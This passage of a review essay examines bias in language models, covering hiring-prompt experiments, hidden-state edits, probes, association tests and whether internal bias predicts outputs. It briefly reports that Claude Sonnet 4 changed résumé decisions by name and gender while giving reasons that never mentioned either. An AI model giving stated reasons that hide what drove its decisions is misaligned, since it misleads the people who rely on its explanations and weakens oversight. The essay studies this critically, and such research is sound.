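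In the hiring task, by contrast, the average scores of the four groups in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 34.91 to 35.07, a gap of 0.16. If the distance from novice to expert in this model were 2, the two pushes would be 20 points apart. They changed the hiring rate by about 50 percentage points, so if the effect were spread evenly, a gap of 0.16 would change the rate by 0.4 percentage points, or less than one résumé in 111. The hiring rate may be more sensitive to the score near the model's normal state, so this calculation can't rule out a larger effect. Steering by 0.16 and counting the changed decisions would test this directly.

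Accepted and rejected applicants also differed very little on this scale, by 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. Compared with that, 0.16 is not trivial, but a gap as small as 0.23 also suggests that expertise, as measured here, plays only a small part in the model's ordinary decisions.

This is clearer in Llama-3-8B. Steering the model away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet without steering, the applicants it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork, but steering away from these had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate only to 88.5% and 85.4%. By contrast, the résumé direction had the largest effect of all on Llama, and scores along it also differed widely between accepted and rejected applicants. The directions for different work qualities are also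 similar to one another, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

### Bias that appears with realistic details

The lack of a gender gap in hiring may also be due to the simple prompts. Fuentes and Mueller adapted their task from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which found that models can look fair when given a bare résumé but biased when the prompt resembles a real vacancy. Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

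They then edited the hidden states to reduce the bias. The table gives the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, for prompts with and without details about Meta. Positive numbers mean a higher interview rate for Black or female candidates.

| Model | Race: simple | Race: realistic | Race: edited | Gender: simple | Gender: realistic | Gender: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
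| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. When given the details about Meta, they favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points and women by about 3 to 6 points.

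Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the talk of diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias stayed about the same size after they removed it. Word vectors link men's names with careers and women's names with family, so anyone predicting decisions from that internal stereotype would expect the models to prefer men.

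The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronoun changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasons. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable skills, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing in part his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

### What the internal edit changed

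The edit is a gentler version of ablation. Karvonen and Marks computed a direction for race and another for gender, using short artificial scenarios that had nothing to do with the résumés. Where ablation sets a hidden state's position along a direction to zero, they set it to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d}\left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_d - b_d\right)\mathbf{u}_d$$

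Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{u}_d$ is the direction for race or gender with length 1, and $b_d$ is the midpoint. For example, if the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8) and men average 1 along it and women 3, the midpoint is 2. The hidden state (1, 2) scores 2.2, so the edit subtracts 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (0.88, 1.84), which scores 2. The researchers applied this edit to every token in every layer. Setting the scores to zero instead of the midpoint had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

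This is better evidence of how the models ordinarily make decisions than steering with a large multiple of a direction, because the edit only removes differences that the prompts themselves produce. The gap in decisions shrank when the edit removed those differences, so the decisions very probably depended on them. The edit also worked when résumés contained no names and the only sign of race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The largest average gap in that test was 7.6 points before the edit, and average gaps were typically below 2.5 points afterwards.

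The edit worked less completely for gender than for race. In Mistral, it removed almost all of the racial gap but left about a third of the gender gap. In Gemma-3 27B, it left more than half of an already small gender gap. These figures are averages across instructions, and the gaps under individual instructions can be larger. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another.

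The edit closed the gap between groups in Gemma-3 12B, but it also raised both groups' acceptance rates, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates to 67% for both. Correcting a bias shouldn't push both groups above the favored group's original rate, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient, perhaps because the race and gender directions carry other information about a candidate. Karvonen and Marks instead attribute changes in acceptance rates here mainly to the correction of bias. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, compared with at most 1.1 for the other three models.

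Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict bias from the internals. Using simple prompts on which the models seemed fair, they looked for sparse autoencoder features related to race or gender that influenced the yes-or-no decision. Models with more such features tended to show more bias in realistic prompts. The researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that they could have found this pattern by chance. A larger test would be useful because it would show whether an internal measurement can reveal a bias before it appears in the output.

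### Writing style and names

Many users never state their gender but write in a way that is more common among women or men. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether style alone changes the help people get. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and expressive adjectives. The other was direct and used few of these features.

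Four models gave plainer and less formal replies to requests in the style associated with women, most consistently for emails and job applications. The differences are modest. In a follow-up experiment with GPT-4, the replies to the two styles differed by less than half a school grade in reading level. The main experiment found a significant difference in word count only for GPT-4's emails, although the abstract also describes the replies as shorter. When GPT-4 judged 105 pairs of letters, it rated the writer of the letter from the direct prompt as more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, and it judged most of the rest to be ties.

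Some of the effect could come from the rewriting. Human raters gave the prompts in the women-associated style 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones and 4.37 for real prompts. One rewritten request for a cover letter contains "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" in consecutive sentences, which few people would write. The word "we" can also change the task. When a prompt proposed writing an email "together", the model's reply opened with a friendly line about being happy to help. Such an opening makes a reply simpler even if the email is the same.

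Van Koevering and Field argue that the models weren't just mirroring the prompts, because a prompt's complexity only weakly predicted the complexity of its reply. But partial mirroring is still a plausible explanation. The two sets of email prompts differed by about 15 points on a formality scale, and GPT-4's replies differed by about 3.

To compare style with an explicit cue, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The names had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the replies. The researchers then trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states, averaged over the whole prompt. The best probes, both at layer 5, identified style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%.

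They take this to mean that explicit gender cues contribute less to the model's computation. A simpler explanation is that the average covers every token in the prompt. Hedges and pronouns occur throughout, while the name usually takes up one or two tokens, so averaging dilutes it. A probe on the name itself would probably do much better. The style probe's accuracy is unsurprising, since the rewriting added the style markers and counting the words "maybe" and "we" would often be enough to identify the style.

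Both probes performed at chance before the first layer, which is odd because the average of the fixed vectors for the words in a prompt should already show whether it is full of hedges. Barenholtz used this kind of baseline, and it did well on much subtler differences. The chance result may indicate a problem in how the researchers extracted or averaged the numbers.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the model encodes the two cues. The abstract places names and style in the same representational space and suggests "shared underlying mechanisms", but the results section concludes that they lie in "largely orthogonal subspaces", meaning at right angles. Both probes peak at layer 5, but unrelated concepts can also be easiest to read at the same layer. If the directions for names and style are at right angles, a shift in style doesn't change the reading for gender, and there is little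 reason to think that the model treats hedging as a sign that the user is a woman, since it may just be responding to the hedging itself. Training a probe on names and testing it on style would help to settle this, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues tested a probe for stated gender on conversations about hobbies.

Van Koevering and Field also swapped hidden states between the two versions of each prompt, one layer at a time. Swaps in the first eight layers changed the model's predictions most. But each swap replaced everything the model had computed about a prompt, including its length and word choice, so the effect isn't specific to style. Steering with a style direction was more specific and made the replies more hesitant, but somewhat stronger steering produced only repeated words.

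Users who write this way may get plainer replies whether or not gender has any role inside the model. The effect on women as a group depends on how often they write such prompts. By contrast, a name's gender can be decoded from the model's internals, but the replies don't measurably change with it.

### Pictures of people whose gender is hidden

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) make the most direct claim that a model holds one association and expresses another. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, they generated pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with their faces hidden or turned away, and showed them to four vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the scene. When the models had to guess "male" or "female", they guessed male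 for most occupations, including some that employ mostly women. They called hairdressers male in 88–97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

Such a model cuts a picture into patches and computes a hidden state for each, as it does for words. To read the internals, the researchers projected these hidden states into the space of the model's word vectors and found the 20 closest words on a list of male and female terms. The score is the number of female words minus the number of male ones, divided by 20, so 14 female and 6 male words give a score of 0.4. The list contains "wife", "husband", "mother" and "father", so family roles are again part of the definition of gender.

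For construction workers and firefighters, the scores were male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, then dropped sharply near the end, sometimes to the male side. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that lets male signals through and suppresses female ones before the model answers.

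Their interventions show that the female signal in the middle layers affects the answer, which supports part of this account. Removing a gender direction from the image's hidden states at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL lowered the share of nurses the model called female from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female answers for three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

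The evidence for a filter is weaker. The model computes its answer from the hidden state of the last text token, and the patches of the picture can only affect that state through attention in earlier layers. By the late layers, the text tokens may already contain the relevant information from the picture, in which case a falling score in the patches would have no effect on the answer. This would also explain why adding the female direction in the late layers didn't change the answers. The researchers caution, however, that hidden states are much larger in those layers, so the same addition is smaller relative to them. Measuring the gender score at the last text token would be a better test for suppression.

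Whatever causes the drop in the female signal seems to start before safety training and to be specific to pictures. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found a milder drop in the base version of Qwen2-VL, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave well. This also complicates their claim that the model "has learned not to express" its bias. When they gave the trained model only the name of an occupation, without a picture, the female signal grew towards the end.

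### Word associations as a substitute for internals

Researchers can't read the hidden states of most commercial models, so *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs only the model's answers. The paper was published in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The work was motivated by GPT-4's good results on standard bias tests. For example, on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information.

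The new test adapts the Implicit Association Test. The researcher gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels after each. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

where $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words from the list $X_a$, stereotypically associated with group $a$, that the model pairs with that group. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Zero means no bias and 1 a perfect stereotype.

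Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped word pairings for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, including those linking women with home and men with careers. They matched each word test with a decision task. For gender and career, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Julia for the weddings workshop and Ben for the management one.

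Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which covers medical settings, is one of the few studies of this kind with a separate category for class. It reports stronger bias for socioeconomic status (an average score of 0.56) than for gender (0.40).

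These tests give the model little room to be neutral. Someone asked to write "girl" or "boy" after "physics" and "literature" may assume the exercise is about stereotypes and answer accordingly, without believing that girls can't do physics. The decisions have a similar problem, because the model has to choose someone to lead the wedding workshop. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 recommended science to female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller difference. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on the preprint, adds that the size of such effects depends on how researchers sample prompts and models, for which they have no agreed standard.

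Bai and colleagues also tested whether the word pairings predict decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the bias score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. A 50% probability at a score of zero would become 73% at a score of one. However, to get matched pairs of results, they had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt, so the word pairings were already in the text when it made the decision. A model that tends to stay consistent with what it has just written would produce a correlation even if the two tasks were otherwise unrelated.

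GPT-4's pairings reportedly predicted its decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did. The embeddings came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, because GPT-4's own internals weren't available. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4's hidden states would have predicted its decisions.

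## Whether internal bias matters for downstream behaviour

If less internal bias meant fairer behaviour, engineers could choose between versions of a model by measuring their hidden states once instead of testing every use separately. Since 2020, researchers have tested for this link by scoring many models on both internal bias and bias in behaviour, then computing the correlation. The correlations range from about zero to nearly one, largely because researchers measured different things.

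### Correlations in word vectors

Much of the early work on debiasing assumed that less biased word vectors would make the programs built on them less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, and knew of no earlier test. They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. They made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart.

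For each set of vectors, they computed the effect size from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and trained a program for a downstream task. The tasks were coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. They measured output bias as the gap between groups in precision or recall.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the clearest link between internal and downstream bias in coreference with word2vec, where they describe the correlation as moderate. They found no correlation in coreference with fastText. For hate speech detection, they found no overall correlation in English, and in Spanish it was absent or negative in nearly every condition. They advised researchers to stop using WEAT to judge debiasing methods and to test applications directly instead.

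In most of these experiments, though, the two scores measured different stereotypes. The WEAT lists covered family, mathematics, science and art, while the coreference test, WinoBias, covers jobs, with sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the work with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT words from the downstream tests themselves. The correlation between WEAT scores and coreference bias was between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists and between 0.83 and 0.91 with the matched ones. Matching raised the correlation much less for hate speech aimed at men or women, where it was between −0.14 and 0.33. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a word list may miss what the program responds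 to.

The improvement may not be due only to better measurement, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to alter the vectors. In the mismatched experiments they altered words for family, science and art, which may have left the job stereotypes almost unchanged and given WEAT little to predict. Their results are still good evidence that strengthening a job stereotype in the vectors makes the program's errors more stereotyped. But even with a WEAT score of zero, the program did noticeably better on stereotypical sentences.

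### From word vectors to hidden states

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 transformers of the GPT-2 generation. One of their upstream measures was CEAT, a version of WEAT for hidden states, and another was how much naming a group raises the probability of certain words. The 24 correlations between these two measures and downstream toxicity or sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. When they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity measures rose in eight of nine cases, in one case from 0.21 to 0.91.

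These figures are rough. Seven of the models couldn't do the text-generation task properly, and with only 12 left, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Cao and colleagues also scored each model by the variance between groups, which doesn't show which group is treated worse, so a model with hostile associations for one religion and hostile outputs about another would count as consistent.

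In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov compared versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned some versions on ordinary data and others on data altered to reduce gender bias, then trained probes to predict gender from the hidden states. They scored the probes by how compactly the gender labels could be encoded using those states. For coreference, this score explained 82% of the variation in output bias, compared with 25% for the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). For predicting occupations from short biographies, it explained between 0.1% and 35%, depending on how they measured output bias.

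The difference between the tasks may come from what their probes predicted. The coreference probe predicted the *stereotypical* gender of job words such as "nurse", while the biography probe predicted the actual gender of the person described, which a model can represent without any stereotype. We should therefore expect the coreference probe to be a better guide to biased outputs.

The 82% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the results fall into two clusters, and a line through two clusters fits well whatever causes the difference between them. Orgad and colleagues trained each of four versions many times, but the two versions trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped scored low on both measures, and the other two scored high on both.

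*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated some of these correlations but computed the internal score from WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data. The score then explained only 2.5% of the variation. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), which compared only five models, likewise found that some internal measures tracked bias in predicting occupations much more closely than others.

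### What fine-tuning adds

A model's internal bias might matter less after fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations and to detect toxic comments. They measured its bias before fine-tuning by how strongly it preferred "she" or "he" in sentences about each occupation, and by how negatively it completed sentences about groups such as Muslims. The correlation with bias after fine-tuning was 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across 50 identity terms. These correlations are across occupations or groups within one model, so they don't show whether a less biased model makes fairer decisions.

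Steed and colleagues therefore changed the model before fine-tuning it. A debiasing method reduced the pronoun preference, but the fine-tuned classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. A version fine-tuned from random parameters, without pre-training, had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the normal model (a correlation of 0.93). They concluded that most of the output bias came from the fine-tuning data.

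The debiasing result is weaker evidence than the random model because the method removes a few directions from the model's vectors, as hard debiasing does, and much of the gender information may remain. Other interventions before fine-tuning have worked better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the effect of an extra round of training against bias can last through ordinary fine-tuning on a new task. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), which studied an older type of network, found that changing the bias in the input vectors changed the bias downstream.

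### How a real link can disappear

A weak correlation between measured internal bias and output bias doesn't necessarily mean that the two biases are weakly linked. If each model's output bias were exactly twice its true internal bias, for example, a noisy measure of internal bias could still correlate weakly with output bias.

| Model | True internal bias | Measured internal bias | Output bias |
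|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The true correlation is 1. With the measured scores, it drops to 0.60, which isn't statistically significant for six models. If the researcher has only models C, D and E, which are fairly similar, the correlation becomes −0.33, and she might conclude that internal bias is harmless or even helpful.

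A standard formula gives the average effect of noise:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{internal}}\,R_{\text{output}}}$$

Here $R$ is the reliability of a measure, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.4. Few bias studies report the reliability of their measures, so it is hard to say how far their correlations fall below the true values.

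Internal and output bias can correlate even if neither affects the other, for example when the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data both describe most nurses as women. Steed and colleagues think this shared pattern explains most of the 0.43 correlation they found.

### Tests on current models

Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about models that people use through prompts. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias. They first checked which of two occupations a model assigned a higher probability as the continuation of a sentence, then asked the same question in a multiple-choice prompt. The bias score for each occupation was the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and how often it did so when the pronoun was "she".

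The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.42 for nationality. An earlier study of the same question, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even when the prompt began with an instruction to be fair.

Sivakumar and colleagues call the first score intrinsic, but it comes from the model's word probabilities, and they didn't examine hidden states. They gave the same model the same sentences twice and scored the answers the same way, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The correlation also ignores the size of the bias, which matters a good deal to users. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt, while the occupations kept nearly the same order.

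*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in Santiago's wealthy neighborhoods, to test for class associations. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points between possible university or school backgrounds for people with a given surname. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status backgrounds for elite surnames than for common ones, with a gap of up to 62 points. Rare surnames without elite connections did not have this effect, so the models weren't just responding to unusual names.

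The same models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Changing an applicant's surname from common to elite hardly changed the score. In five models, the difference was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three did not clearly favour elite names, although Llama 4 Maverick scored them slightly higher. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20.

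That correlation is very weak evidence. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The correlation also depends on the units, because X used raw score differences, and two of the models use a much narrower range of scores than the others. With the standardized differences from the same paper, the correlation is −0.19. The decisions also showed almost no bias for any measure to predict, much like models C to E in the invented table.

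The lack of bias in the decisions is the more useful result because it shows that a model can associate a surname with wealth very strongly without the surname affecting its decisions when there is better evidence about the applicant. This is less certain for more realistic applications, since Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender gaps in hiring that appeared only after they added details about the employer. X removed the explicit scoring weights in one version and still found no reliable preference for elite names, but he didn't run the planned repeat in English because the project had passed its $6.75 budget limit.

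### Stored associations can come back

Orgad and colleagues argue that internal bias matters even when a model's current outputs look fair. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on data with the genders balanced within each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap in accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but a gender probe still worked nearly as well as before. They then retrained only the model's last layer, which picks an occupation, on the original data. The correlation rose to 0.70, and they call this kind of debiasing superficial.

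One objection is that the bias may have come from the biased data used to retrain the layer. Steed and colleagues found that a few mentions of a word like "gay" in the fine-tuning data were enough to give a randomly initialized model the usual biases.

Another of their experiments answers this objection. They deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity classifier's fine-tuning data. The normal model kept nearly the same pattern of bias across groups (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but the pattern disappeared in the random model (0.09). The normal classifier still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, an association that must have come from the earlier training because the fine-tuning data no longer contained the word.

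An internal association is most likely to matter when the later training data contains few examples of a group. Engineers building a résumé screener will probably have plenty of examples of men and women, but may have few that mention a working-class accent or a childhood on benefits.

### Testing outputs directly

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think that anyone worried about biased decisions should measure decisions. This avoids having to interpret a probe, and it has become cheap. The 8,256 responses in the surname study cost about $3.

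The usual reply is that nobody can test every situation, and small changes in a test can reverse its result. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write profiles of people and recorded the politics they gave each person. Llama-3.1-70B made people of every generation mostly liberal when only a name suggested their age, but it made every person conservative when the prompt said "Baby Boomer". The model may not have inferred age from the names, but someone who had run only the first test would have missed the stereotype.

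But *Choose Your Lenses* showed that internal measures depend on wording too. A study would settle the matter if it measured internal bias first and then correctly predicted which models would discriminate in untested situations. Karvonen and Marks tried something close to this with a few models and regard their result as tentative. Until someone does it on a larger scale, a varied set of output tests is the safer choice for people deploying a model. Internal measures are most useful for checking whether a repair has reduced the bias inside the model as well as in its outputs.

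### Harm without a decision

Steed and colleagues extend Blodgett and colleagues' point about demeaning portrayals to pre-trained models, and describe the models' internal biases as harmful even before anyone uses the models for a task. On this view, internal bias matters whether or not it predicts downstream behaviour, so the weak correlations are not a reason to dismiss it.

However, a hidden state doesn't portray anyone to a reader. A user who reads a story in which every cleaner is stupid has reason to feel insulted, but nobody reads the 4,096 numbers behind the story. It is plausible that when millions of people use the same model in many different ways, a strong association will almost certainly appear in some of its text, but the harm then still depends on the outputs. Blodgett and colleagues' argument is a good reason to test stories and conversations as well as hiring decisions,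 but it gives much less support to treating a probe score as a harm.

### Knowledge that a fair model needs

Limisiewicz and colleagues, and Wang, Phan and colleagues, hold that a competent model needs some information about gender and stereotypes. The surname study gives an example for class. Researchers mapped the surnames of more than four million residents of Santiago and found a distinct cluster of elite names. A model that has learned this has accurate information about Chile that a historian or novelist might want to use.

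The edits to the Llama models showed that knowledge and prejudice are hard to separate inside a model, so an internal score that treats all information about gender as bias will penalize some useful knowledge. The coreference probe used by Orgad and colleagues is a better basis for an internal score, because it tested whether the model represented "nurse" as female when nothing in the sentence indicated the nurse's gender.

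Belinkov's warning that a model may never use what a probe can decode also applies here. Orgad and colleagues trained an occupation classifier on top of a frozen RoBERTa model. Balancing the classifier's training data reduced its output bias, although the hidden states stayed the same. A probe score alone is therefore a poor predictor of downstream bias, because the same internal information can lead to different decisions depending on the classifier. The information could still cause harm if someone else trained a new classifier on it.

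### What alignment training changes

Companies train chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, a process often called alignment. If this training removes the underlying associations, bias should fall both inside the model and in its answers. If it only stops the model from expressing them, output tests will make the model look less biased than it is.

Much of the evidence favours the second possibility. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning. The bias shrank somewhat, but the scores for individual occupations before and after tuning still correlated at more than 0.98. The surname study found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.4 Mini always declined to guess a person's background from a surname when it was allowed to, but when it had to answer, it gave elite surnames 41 more high-status points than common ones. Both studies show that the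 association remains available to the model, but neither examined hidden states, so they don't show where it is stored or in what form.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared aligned language models with unaligned versions, using words such as "black" and "white" that can refer to race or colour. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned models were less likely to represent the words as racial in their early layers. These models did well when asked openly about race, but alignment had increased their bias in word-association tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't represent race, it also doesn't activate what it has learned about avoiding racism. When they steered the models to represent race more strongly, the bias fell.

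This finding is a problem for any method that treats less internal information as an improvement. The aligned models would have scored better on a probe for race in exactly the cases where their answers were worse. Orgad and colleagues found a milder example, in which repeating biographies of the rarer gender made gender much easier to decode but slightly reduced some measures of output bias.

It isn't clear how far the result applies beyond race. "Woman" and "husband" are hardly ambiguous, so a model is unlikely to fail to detect gender in the same way. Class may be a closer parallel, because many of its words have other meanings, as in "common bird", "poor excuse", "upper shelf" and "rich sauce". Repeating the experiment with these words could show whether aligned models also fail to detect class when the context is unclear.

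### What a measure of class would have to predict

Studies of outputs suggest that class affects what models write in several ways, some of which work against each other. For example, a user's income can affect how complex the answers are and how expensive the suggestions are. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied writing style in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube video captions, had them write the rest, and compared the results with the originals on 94 features.

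The models adapted only slightly to the writer's class. They reproduced some differences, such as the greater use of pronouns and verbs in lower-status posts. When the prompt stated the writer's status, they often exaggerated the differences, for instance by making the gap in word length larger than it was among real writers. They reversed other differences. Upper-status writers wrote shorter posts in the original data, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for them.

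Some of these differences may reflect topic more than class. The researchers found lower-status writers through forums about poverty and saving money, and upper-status ones through hobbies such as golf and sailing. Someone asking for help with a debt will probably write "I" more often than someone comparing sails, whatever their income.

Users' prompts also differ by class. For *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their prompts to chatbots. People who placed themselves near the bottom of the social ladder wrote an average of 27.0 words per prompt, compared with 18.4 for those near the top. The lower group also used slightly more concrete language and was more likely to write "hello" and "thank you". A simple classifier that used only the words in a prompt did only a little better than always guessing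 the most common class (a macro-F1 of 39 against 25), so a single prompt is weak evidence of the user's class.

A single internal score for "class" probably couldn't predict all of this, because it would have to be high when a model exaggerates working-class vocabulary and low when the same model ranks Chilean applicants. Separate measures for separate outcomes seem more promising. For advice, a researcher could take real prompts, add or remove greetings and vary the length without changing the request, then check whether the model's internal estimate of the user's income changes and whether the price of what it recommends changes with it.
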